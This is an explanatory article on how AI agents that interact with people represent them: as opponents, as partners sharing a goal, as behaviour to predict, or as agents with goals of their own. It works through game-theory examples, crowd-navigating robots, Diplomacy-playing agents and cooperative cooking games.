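# How AI agents model the people they interact with, and what follows when human goals are left out

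## What it means for an agent to represent a person's goals

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions. Many agents interact with people. Driving software shares the road with pedestrians and motorists, a household robot works around the family, and an assistant program answers whoever writes to it. The right action usually depends on what those people do, so designers have to give the agent some model of them. The agent can treat a person as an opponent, a partner with the same goal, a pattern of behaviour to predict, or someone with their own goals that it must learn. Researchers in game theory, robotics and machine learning have tried all four approaches. How much an agent loses when its designers leave out people's goals is disputed.

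### Two vehicles on a narrow road

An automated van meets a car on a road only wide enough for one vehicle. The van's software is the agent, and a person drives the car. Each can drive on, or pull into a passing place and wait. A utility (or reward) is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, and each party's goal is to make its own utility high. Suppose getting through first has a utility of 30 and getting through second has a utility of 20. If both wait, they lose time sorting it out and get 10 each. If both drive on, they crash and get −100 each.

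A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The agent's best response is the policy with the highest average reward given the person's policy. If the car's driver drives on with probability p, the van's average reward is 30 − 130p for driving on and 10 + 10p for waiting. These are equal at p = 1/7, so the van should drive on if its estimate of p is below 1/7 and wait if it is higher.

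Game theorists call a pair of policies an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. In one equilibrium on this road, the van goes and the car waits; in another, the car goes and the van waits. In a third, each drives on at random one time in seven, so they crash in one meeting out of 49. Knowing both parties' utilities therefore does not settle who will wait. On real roads, a convention often does. Under the UK Highway Code (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*), drivers on single-track roads should give way to traffic coming uphill whenever they can.

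Theorists also sort games by how the parties' utilities relate. In a zero-sum game, one party's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a fully cooperative game, all parties have the same utility function. In a general-sum game, the utilities may partly agree and partly conflict. The narrow road is a general-sum game because both parties want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first.

### Predicting actions, knowing goals, foreseeing responses

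*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, defines a model of another party as a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction about that party. The prediction may be about the party's next action, goals, plans or general class of behaviour, such as "aggressive". For an agent that interacts with people, it is useful to distinguish what a person will do, what the person wants, and how the person will respond to the agent, because the agent can be right about the first without knowing the other two.

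Say the van's makers have a year of recordings from the road, in which 5 percent of oncoming drivers drove on and the rest waited. The 5 percent figure is accurate and well below one in seven, so the van drives on. It earns 30 in nineteen meetings out of twenty and crashes in the twentieth, for an average of 23.5. But suppose the 5 percent were people in a hurry, who always drove on and counted on the other vehicle to pull in, while everyone else had time to spare and always waited. Then the average was correct, but no individual driver had a 5 percent chance of driving on. An agent that could tell who was in a hurry would wait for those people and drive on for the others. It would earn 29.5 on average and never crash.

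A better behaviour model might close that gap, even though such models are fitted to past actions with no account of why people took them. If people in a hurry drive faster, a model that uses the car's speed can identify them without representing hurry. Knowledge of goals is more useful when circumstances change. If a hospital opens at the end of the road and the share of hurried drivers rises to 20 percent, waiting becomes the better choice, at 12 against 4. An agent that connects hospitals with hurry could work this out on the first day, whereas one that relies on the old frequency has to collect new recordings, some of them of crashes.

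If the van has good brakes, it can roll forward and pull in only if the car keeps coming. Against the drivers in the recordings, this plan also earns 29.5, and it requires no knowledge of anyone's goals. But people who meet the van regularly notice that it always yields to a car that keeps coming. Getting through first is worth 30 to them and waiting only 20, so they stop waiting, and from then on the van earns 20. The recordings were accurate, but they were made before the van was on the road.

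Roboticists make a similar distinction. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, define a person's policy as a function of the state of the world and the person's current goal. They identify two main families of robots meant to help at home without instructions. One family infers the person's goal and plans towards it. The other learns the person's routine, predicts their next actions and carries them out, which amounts to averaging over all the goals that could explain those actions. A robot that infers goals but ignores habits cannot use the time of day to predict that someone will want coffee at eight, or tell that they take cream and sugar until the cream is already in. A robot that copies routines ignores the structure that intentions give to behaviour. When Patel and Chernova replaced the fixed model of the user with a language model that simulated a person adjusting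 to the robot, the earlier methods performed much worse, and some made more work than they saved. Because the person was simulated, this result is more direct evidence of the weakness of the old tests than of what would happen in a real household.

Which kind of prediction works better may depend on the task. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents ROTE, a method that predicts behaviour as if the other party were following a script. In a game about moving blocks, ROTE did better than human observers on repetitive tasks but worse on goal-directed ones, although this distinction did not account for all of the variation.

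The abilities also support one another. Most robots that infer goals do so passively, by watching until a person's actions reveal the goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that chooses its own actions partly to get the person to reveal their goal, in tasks where the same actions can fit several goals. The van could do something similar by slowing early and watching whether the car speeds up. To learn from the car's response, though, the van's software needs some idea of how hurried and unhurried people respond to a van that slows.

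### What the two simple game types discard

A piece of arithmetic shows what an agent's designers give up when they assume a zero-sum or a fully cooperative game. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that any pair of payoffs (a, b) splits in exactly one way into a shared part, equal for both parties, and an opposed part, in which one gains what the other loses:

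(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

When the van goes first the payoffs are (30, 20). The shared part is 25 for each, and the opposed part is 5 for the agent and −5 for the person. For the crash, at (−100, −100), the shared part is −100 for each and the opposed part is zero. The whole road looks like this:

| Agent | Person | Utilities (agent, person) | Shared part | Opposed part |
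|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | waits | (30, 20) | (25, 25) | (5, −5) |
| waits | drives on | (20, 30) | (25, 25) | (−5, 5) |
| waits | waits | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |
| drives on | drives on | (−100, −100) | (−100, −100) | (0, 0) |

In a zero-sum game, the shared part is zero everywhere. With only the opposed column of the table, driving on is the better choice for each party whatever the other does, so both drive on, and the crash counts as a draw. In a fully cooperative game, the opposed part is zero everywhere. With only the shared column, the table still shows how bad the crash is, but the two good outcomes tie at 25, so it no longer shows that the person might mind always being the one who waits.

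Designers seldom make this split. More often they write down the agent's utilities and derive the person's from them by a fixed rule, and the results are just as odd. Under the zero-sum assumption, the person's utilities are the agent's with the sign flipped, so the person appears to value a crash at +100. The van's safest policy is then to wait thirteen times in fourteen, because its model says the driver wants to ram it. If the designers assume full cooperation instead, they copy the agent's utilities unchanged, and the person appears to value the van's going first at 30 and going first themselves at only 20. The van then drives on and expects the person to pull in willingly. The two assumptions produce nearly opposite driving on the same road, and neither uses the person's actual utilities.

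The split requires the two utilities to be comparable, so that 10 points for the agent and 10 points for the person mean the same amount of good. Kalai and Kalai meet this requirement by measuring both in money. In one of their examples, two hot-dog sellers each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose independently, both go to the beach and earn $400 between them. If the second seller went to the airport instead, the total would be $680. The split would give the first seller $440 and the second $240, with the first paying the second $160 for moving.

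Most of what people want on a road or at home has no such unit. Doubling all the person's numbers in the table leaves that person's choices unchanged, since every preference keeps its order and relative strength. But the payoffs (30, 20) become (30, 40), and the opposed part changes sign. The crash becomes (−100, −200), and on paper the agent now comes out of it 50 points ahead. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, extend the theory to parties with private information, but only for matters that both sides can check afterwards. They give the satisfaction of owning a work of art as an example of what this excludes. To weigh its own utility against a person's, an agent needs a common scale, which it cannot get from the person's behaviour alone.

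### Azaria's argument

In *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (2022), Amos Azaria, a computer scientist at Ariel University in Israel, argues against leaving out human goals. Azaria observes that people are poor game theorists. The wording of a choice sways them, they lack self-control, and they do not always know their own preferences. An agent that assumes perfect rationality therefore tends to do badly with them. But people still pursue goals, even if clumsily, and Azaria objects that the four usual methods let a designer avoid asking what those goals are.

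Two of the methods are the simple games just described, which derive the person's goal from the agent's. The third fits a behaviour model to past actions and then plans the agent's best response to it. The fourth is model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward in which situations and treats the person as part of the environment. Such an agent could in principle learn how people adapt to it, but it needs so much interaction that developers usually train it in simulation, where no people are present to adapt.

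Azaria thinks that almost nothing in life is purely competitive or purely cooperative. Two people playing chess usually both want to enjoy themselves, a married couple share some goals and not others, and a shop's chatbot is meant both to help customers and to sell them things. This is persuasive about life but less so about engineering, where the harm from assuming otherwise depends on the task. A chess program, for example, can play superbly without representing its opponent's enjoyment.

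Azaria's account of usual practice also needs qualifying. Albrecht and Stone's survey, published four years earlier, covers methods that reconstruct another party's utilities, recognise its plans, or reason about what it believes about the agent, and it traces plan recognition back to the 1970s. The essay *Multi-Agent Systems* also says that traditional designs treated other parties as part of the environment, but it describes a good deal of work that represents people's beliefs and preferences, including in settings such as traffic where nobody shares an overall goal. Azaria himself names one exception, a negotiation game called Colored Trails. He can fairly be read as describing a habit among designers, to which alternatives existed when he wrote. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) provide some independent evidence of this habit in *(Ir)rationality in AI*. They found that research on dealing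 with irrational parties had centred on adversarial settings and human opponents, and they doubted that the resulting methods would suit cooperative settings.

Azaria argues that the habit causes five problems. His short position paper contains no new experiment, so each is a claim to test.

An agent cannot give weight to a goal that it does not represent, but representing a person's goal does not guarantee kindness, since a swindler also studies what the victim wants. Despite the claim that the usual methods always produce selfish agents, selfishness depends on what the agent's designers tell it to maximise. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, Shapira and Azaria (2022) tested an agent with people on a simulated single-track road. They had it give weight to the person's outcome but still called it selfish, because it did so only to raise its own score.

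Azaria also claims that a model of actions alone generalises poorly to people with different goals, such as the drivers hurrying to the new hospital, and that it needs far more data than a model that includes goals. The claim about data is not obviously true, because someone has to find out the goals, and an agent that infers them from behaviour is working from the same recordings as before. Any saving in data then comes from the added assumption that people act, however imperfectly, to increase some utility. Azaria recognises this difficulty and suggests also asking people, through surveys or questions about why they did a particular thing.

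The fourth claim is that an agent without a model of goals cannot foresee how people will adapt to it. Azaria's example is a self-driving car that stops on a highway whenever it predicts that a pedestrian will cross. People may learn that they can cross highways, and children may step forward just to make the car brake. A designer can reduce some of this danger without knowing anyone's goals, by fitting a new behaviour model after the agent has been among people for a while and repeating the process. Azaria proposes this as one of several remedies and notes that it does not directly use the person's utility.

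The last term, overestimation bias, is the tendency of a plan chosen because it looks best under an inaccurate model to earn less than predicted. Adaptation caused this bias in the van example, where the predicted payoff was 29.5 and the actual payoff was 20. Model error can also cause it when nobody adapts, because a planner that searches for the highest predicted payoff will tend to find the places where the model is too optimistic. A model of the person's goals can be wrong in the same way, so adding goals would reduce the bias only if it improved predictions where the planner relies on them.

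## Treating the person as an opponent

An agent does not need to predict what a person will do if it prepares for the worst they could do. In a two-player zero-sum game, this cautious policy is also the best one against a perfect player, so it suits chess and poker programs. On roads and in crowds, where most people want to avoid a collision as much as the agent does, the same caution can leave the agent unable to move.

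### A guarantee without a model of the person

Suppose an agent and a person each secretly choose "high" or "low". If both choose high, the person pays the agent 2 points. If both choose low, the person pays 1. If they choose differently, the agent pays 1. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Person: high | Person: low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: high | 2 | −1 |
| Agent: low | −1 | 1 |

If the agent always makes the same choice, a person who notices can win a point every round, so the agent should randomise. If it chooses high with probability x, it earns on average 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 when the person chooses high, and −x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2x when the person chooses low. Both equal 0.2 at x = 2/5, so an agent that chooses high with that probability averages 0.2 points a round whatever the person does. The person can also hold the agent to an average of 0.2 by choosing high with probability 2/5.

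John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number like this, called its value. Write A for the table of the agent's payoffs, x for the agent's probabilities over the rows and y for the person's probabilities over the columns, so that xᵀAy is the agent's average payoff. The minimax theorem states that

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v

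The left side is the most the agent can guarantee if the person knows its policy and picks the most damaging reply. The middle is the lowest average payoff the person can hold the agent to. The agent needs to know only its own payoffs to find its equilibrium policy. The guarantee holds even if the person isn't trying to win, because the minimum on the left covers everything the person could do.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to explain why self-play has worked so well in chess, Go and poker, even without human data. Given enough computing power, an agent that trains against copies of itself can in principle find an equilibrium policy for any finite two-player zero-sum game. If the game is balanced, that policy will not lose on average to any opponent.

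However, the guaranteed score may be well below the best score available. Against a person who chooses high six times in ten, the equilibrium policy still earns 0.2, while always choosing high would earn 0.8. An agent would need some model of this person to know that, and it would risk losing a point a round if the person switched to low. In larger games, people also make mistakes that lose them points against any sound play, so an equilibrium policy can beat weak players comfortably without a model, but it needs one to take full advantage of a particular person's weaknesses.

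### Outside zero-sum games

In any game, an agent can work out an average payoff it can guarantee itself, whatever the other party wants. In a zero-sum game, a capable opponent will hold the agent to that average, so the agent can't expect more. In other games, the other party may not want to keep the agent's payoff that low.

On the narrow road, the van's worst-case policy is to wait thirteen times in fourteen. This guarantees an average of about 11.4 points, well below the 20 the van earned by yielding to drivers who always kept coming. The policy can still lead to crashes, because protecting the average score requires the van to drive on once in fourteen meetings.

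That calculation also allows the other driver only two actions. A driver who wanted the van to lose could swerve into the passing place and hit it while it waited. Once the designers add this action, every plan that puts the van on the road has a worst case of −100. If staying in the depot is worth 0, the safest plan is never to leave. Real drivers could swerve too, but hardly any want to, and designers rely on that fact about people's goals whenever they put a vehicle on the road. Azaria doubts that even a pistol duel is zero-sum, because either duellist may give up, escape or only wound the other.

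### Robots that freeze in crowds

Real robots have a problem similar to that of the van in its depot. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a way through usually exists. The idea goes back at least to *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010).

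Robots freeze in crowds partly because their predictions are uncertain. A planner can predict roughly where a pedestrian will be in half a second, but the region of possible positions grows the further ahead it predicts. In a crowd these regions merge, and a planner that must avoid all of them has no path left. But Trautman argues that a robot could freeze even if it knew everyone's path exactly. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to go round them, although they would have made room. A robot can therefore freeze without assuming that anyone is hostile, if its planner ignores that the people around it also want to avoid a collision.

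Trautman instead predicted the paths of the robot and the people jointly, so that each path curved around the others. A second version also accounted for the several destinations each person might have. In 488 runs in a busy university dining hall, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely twice as often as the joint planner, and more than three times as often as the version with destinations. At close to one person per square metre, the version with destinations did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. A destination is a very simple goal, but including it appears to have made the robot safer.

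Assuming that people will make way can also go wrong. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build block towers, two at a time, in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot moved between the workstations. The people were busy with their own task and were neither opponents nor partners of the robot. The study compared five ways of predicting their movements, including no prediction. The two cooperative methods, which allowed for mutual avoidance, did not do better overall. At both of the study's sites, people did less than the robot to avoid collisions, and at one site their movements on average brought a collision slightly closer. A robot that ignored people achieved higher combined productivity than either cooperative method. It moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second, which probably gave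 people time to walk round it, and they could not be relied on to avoid a car in the same way.

Worst-case planning is easier to defend when it is used only to prevent collisions, because the harm from an error is severe and physical limits restrict what the worst case can be. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses reachability analysis, which determines whether a robot in a given state can still avoid a collision. The analysis accounts for how hard the robot can brake and steer, and it can assume that moving obstacles do the most harmful thing they can.

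In a simplified case, a van travelling at 10 metres a second brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops in 2 seconds, over 10 metres. A pedestrian who walks at up to 2 metres a second could cover 4 metres in that time. So if nobody is within 4 metres of the stretch the van needs for stopping, it can stop before anyone gets in its way. This calculation uses the pedestrians' top speed, not their intentions. On a busy street, though, someone is nearly always that close, so the van has to slow down. At 2 metres a second it stops within 0.4 metres, and only people within 0.8 metres of that stretch could get in its way.

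An agent can instead plan with whatever model of people works best and use the worst case only to limit its choices. To do this, Derajić also builds safety filters that change another controller's command as little as necessary to keep a safe manoeuvre available. Azaria suggests a milder caution, in which the agent fits several models of the person and prepares for the worst action any of them predicts.

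Caution can slow a robot down even when it doesn't plan for the worst case. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a planner that kept well clear of people's predicted paths had no collisions in 300 trials, but it tended to wait for the crowd to clear. The ordinary version's success rate fell from 78 percent in sparse crowds to 18 percent in dense ones. People do not necessarily mind a robot that waits. *Look Further* (2026) cites a user study in which people rated a robot that stopped for them as the most polite and trustworthy, and one that passed them quickly as the least.

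### Self-play Diplomacy with one opponent and with six

The board game Diplomacy has provided the most thorough test of whether methods designed for opponents also work with people who are sometimes allies. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Attacks often need support, so players have to help one another even though only one of them can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and must signal through their moves. When a game ends in a draw, a common scoring rule gives each player a share proportional to the square of their number of centres.

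*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained an early agent on more than 150,000 human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play.

They first tried a two-player variant, France against Austria, to which the minimax theorem applies. DORA scored 87 percent over 26 games against top players, or 78 percent after a statistical correction for luck. The researchers also froze DORA and trained another program solely to defeat it, which in effect gave that program a perfect opponent model. The new program won 90.5 percent of the time, or 85.8 percent when DORA searched for extra moves during play. DORA did not have the theorem's full guarantee because self-play only approximates the equilibrium in a game this large.

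With seven players, equally good agents would score 14.3 percent each. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11 percent, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 percent. DORA also played poorly with a second version of itself that the researchers had trained from a different random starting point. When they placed one copy of either version among six of the other, the lone agent scored between 3 and 8 percent.

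The seven-player game is still zero-sum in the sense that the scores always add up to 100 percent. But two players can now gain together at the expense of a third, so the two-player guarantee no longer applies. To gain together they must coordinate, because a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Many conventions for choosing these orders would work equally well, and each run of self-play apparently settled on its own. Human irrationality cannot explain DORA's weakness among human-like agents, since DORA had the same weakness among copies of its sibling.

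### Keeping the plan close to human play

An agent that simply imitates people knows their conventions, but it tends to play worse than the people it learned from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combine imitation with planning in a method called piKL. Let τ(a) be the probability that a policy imitated from people gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the expected value of that action. The method chooses the policy π that maximises

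Σ π(a) Q(a) − c · Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the expected value of the policy. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from human play. It is zero when π and τ are the same. The penalty weight c, which the researchers write as λ, sets the price of departing. The solution is

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/c) ÷ Σ τ(b) · exp(Q(b)/c)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Suppose a player can support a neighbour, hold or attack the neighbour, and that these have expected scores of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30. People in this position choose them 70, 25 and 5 percent of the time. The formula then gives:

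| Penalty weight c | Support | Hold | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large (pure imitation) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| 0.01 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

If two actions have equal value, the agent chooses them in the same ratio as people do, so when several conventions are equally good, it follows the human one. If people never choose an action, τ is zero and the agent never chooses it, however good it is.

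In Diplomacy the value of an action depends on what the other six players do, so the agent has to work out all seven policies together:

1. It draws up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy.
2. Each player in the calculation picks one of these actions at random, using their current policy.
3. For each player, the agent updates Q, the average value of every available action against the actions that the others have picked so far. A neural network estimates how good the resulting positions are.
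4. It recomputes every player's policy from Q and τ. In early rounds an extra term keeps the policies from changing too sharply.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, averages its own policies over the rounds and picks its real move from the result.

With c at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as high as imitation did against six imitation agents. With c at 0.001, which pulled the agent slightly towards human play, it did better than search without the penalty by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy. By comparison, DORA predicted only 29.1 percent of human orders.

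### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) used piKL in self-play training to build an agent called Diplodocus. It assumes that each of the other players' c is drawn from a range of values, so some rely heavily on habit and others mostly pursue their score. Diplodocus itself plays with a low c, so it can expect human-like play from others without imitating their mistakes.

In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. Everyone was anonymous, and people knew an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which was trained to give the best response to the imitation policy. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, people and agents, who played at least five games, and the margins are one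 standard error.

| Agent | Preparation for human players | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play, strong pull towards human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play, range extends to a weaker pull | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | best response to an imitation of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | self-play alone | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, or that it is clearly better than BRBot at playing with people. A contractor also ended roughly the first 80 games too early. The gap between DORA and the other three is much larger, so the tournament most clearly shows the value of human data. BRBot, which placed sixth, is a clear example of the approach Azaria criticises, because it plays a best response to a fixed behaviour model. Diplodocus had a wide lead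 over BRBot in a larger test, 28 or 29 percent to 18, but the other players in that test were all programs.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. They found DORA poor at working with others. One thought it misjudged people because it expected neighbours to make their best move even when they might prefer revenge. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed sharply about which version was better.

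### Human goals or human habits

In the piKL formula, Q is a player's expected score, so every modelled player pursues a goal, and τ represents people's habits. If τ gives all actions equal probability, the method reduces to quantal response, a standard model in economics in which people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one.

The prediction results suggest that most of the accuracy came from modeling people's habits. In chess, Jacob and colleagues added search to an imitation model, which makes nearly the same trade-off between value and human play. The share of moves it predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for players rated around 1100. Knowing the aim of the game helped more with people who planned well, but the gain was small for both groups. In Diplomacy, adding search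 made the agent far stronger but brought no clear gain in accuracy over imitation.

The goal in these models also comes from the rulebook. Every player is assumed to want a higher score, and the wish for revenge, an interesting game or a loyal ally is represented only as far as it has influenced the imitation policy τ. That influence would be of little help if circumstances changed. For example, if the organisers switched to a scoring rule that split a draw equally among the survivors, the designers could retrain the agent's value estimates by self-play, with no new human games, but τ would still pull the agent towards the way people played under the old rule.

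Diplodocus-High had a similar difficulty with individual players. One of the experts noticed that it kept proposing its favoured alliance after the other player had declined, and often tried to side with a player who was attacking it. It modelled people's general tendencies well, but not what a particular neighbour wanted. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) had listed agents that reason about other players' incentives, for example by returning favours, as a question for future work. Diplodocus answers that question only in part, because it models every player as having the same incentive.

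*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), finds that evaluation is most standardised for agents playing well-defined games, while validated models of human players are still less established. Researchers have since used piKL to model the person in building tasks, where the agent has to find out what the person is trying to build.

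## Assuming the person shares the agent's goal

In the simplest fully cooperative games, the agent and the person both know their shared utility function from the start. For example, two cooks might earn 20 points for every soup they serve, whoever carries the bowl. (Researchers also study games in which only the person knows the shared utility at first.) Even when both know the shared utility, the agent needs a model of the person. It can work out the best joint plan and carry out its half, but the plan succeeds only if the person carries out the other half.

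*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show that the effect of a person's mistakes depends on whether the person shares the agent's goal. In a zero-sum game, the agent prepares for the worst by choosing a branch that guarantees it 3 points, so a mistake by the person can only help it, and it gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent chooses the branch with the best joint result, 8 points, but the person makes the wrong move and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

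### Two ways round a kitchen

Partners can also fail each other without anyone making a mistake. Suppose an agent and a person carry ingredients round a counter in the middle of a kitchen, along a passage only wide enough for one. If both go clockwise, or both go anticlockwise, they serve 10 soups in a game. If they go opposite ways, they keep blocking each other and serve 2. Because they share one utility function, each outcome needs only one number:

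| | Person: clockwise | Person: anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: clockwise | 10 | 2 |
| Agent: anticlockwise | 2 | 10 |

If the partner goes clockwise with probability q, going clockwise earns 2 + 8q on average and going anticlockwise earns 10 − 8q, so clockwise is better whenever q is above one half. Suppose that in the early, nearly random stage of self-play, each copy goes clockwise 52 percent of the time. Clockwise then earns 6.16 and anticlockwise 5.84, so both copies shift towards clockwise. That raises q and widens the gap, until both go clockwise every time. A run that started at 48 percent would end with both going anticlockwise.

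Each agent serves 10 soups when paired with a copy of itself. In cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs, about half the pairs go in the same direction and the average falls to 6. With people who go anticlockwise 70 percent of the time, the clockwise agent averages 4.4 soups and the anticlockwise agent 7.6, though their training scores were identical. As on the narrow road, knowing the utilities is not enough to determine which equilibrium to choose.

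An agent that took whichever direction the person took in the previous game would do much better than one that never changes direction. Over ten games with someone who always goes the same way, it would average 6 soups in the first game and 10 in each of the others, for a total of 96 rather than 60. Self-play doesn't teach an agent to do this, because by the end of training its partner, a copy of itself, never goes the other way.

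*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a signalling game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and either player can opt out of a round for 0. There are 24 ways to match the signals to the numbers, and a pair that trains together can settle on any of them and score 1 every round. If Bob meets an Alice whose code was picked at random, on average only one signal in four means what he expects, so he loses half a point a round. He would do better to opt out until he had learned her code.

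Something similar happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own and can give only a few kinds of hint. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, and the teams scored barely above zero out of a possible 25. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no person would immediately understand.

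### Training with an imitation of people

To measure the problem in play with people, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens pose different difficulties. In Cramped Room the cooks bump into each other, in Coordination Ring they have to agree on a direction, and in Forced Coordination neither can make a soup alone.

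The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a small population of three. They prepared a third kind of agent with recordings of people:

1. They recorded people playing with other people, which gave 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen.
2. They divided these into two halves and fitted a behaviour model to each. They used one model as a training partner and kept the other as a human stand-in for tests.
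3. The agent learned by trial and error to score with the first model. In four of the kitchens it began with self-play and met the model gradually, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to let the partner do all the work.

The self-play agents scored far less with the human stand-in than with their own copies, and struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained with a model of human behaviour did much better. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and was about level with the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the stand-in could not do.

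The self-play agents failed in much the same way as in the ring example. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring they usually kept to one direction for each part of the task and repeatedly collided with the person until the person gave way. The agent trained on human data used both pots, and it tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

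Some people did not share the agent's goal. In many games they mostly watched the agent or got in its way, and Carroll and colleagues suspected they were looking for situations where it would fail. The main analysis excludes these games. With them included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense in a study of coordination, but it means the main result applies to people who had accepted the agent's goal as their own.

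Carroll and colleagues asked whether any model of people helps. They did not compare models of behaviour with models of goals, as other researchers have done in driving. They also could not rule out that the imitation helped simply because it was less predictable than a self-play partner. If so, other kinds of variety might work as well, without recordings of people.

### Partners at several skill levels

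Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried exactly that. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play from different random starting points, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save a copy of each before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert.
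3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with randomly chosen ones. Since they cannot change, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

In the ring kitchen, such a pool would include partners who go around in each direction. No single direction would suit them all, so the agent would do better if it watched its partner before choosing a direction. The agent's neural network has a memory, so it can use what the partner has done so far in the game.

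Training the agent with partners of different skill levels greatly improved its scores, apparently because an agent trained only with fully trained partners doesn't learn what to do when its partner strays from the task. With a human stand-in, the agent trained with varied partners averaged 10.6 soups a game, compared with 4.7 for the agent trained only with fully trained ones. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

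In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served the most soups, and people preferred it to the agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population of agents, or with a model that imitated people. It was also closest to people in how evenly it used the two pots, while all the other agents strongly favoured one.

This was good evidence that an agent could work with people without any human data, at least in this game. It was weaker evidence that human data is inferior, because the rival agent's training partner had learned from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen. Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs a known, fixed reward, and that the agents it produces may work poorly with people who have a different goal. The 96 training partners differ in skill and convention, but the skilled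 ones all learned to pursue the same score.

### Partners with preferences of their own

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, a team can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup, because it scores faster. When the agent trained with them met a partner who wanted tomato soup, it put onions into the partner's half-filled pots, which made the soups worthless. The pool included less skilled versions of the onion cooks, but training with them had not prepared the agent for someone who was deliberately collecting tomatoes.

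Yu and colleagues therefore give simulated partners a hidden utility function, a weighted sum of events in the game:

hidden utility = w₁ × (number of times event 1 happens) + w₂ × (number of times event 2 happens) + …

One partner might get 10 points for picking up a tomato and lose 10 for picking up an onion. Training, which they call Hidden-Utility Self-Play, goes as follows:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random.
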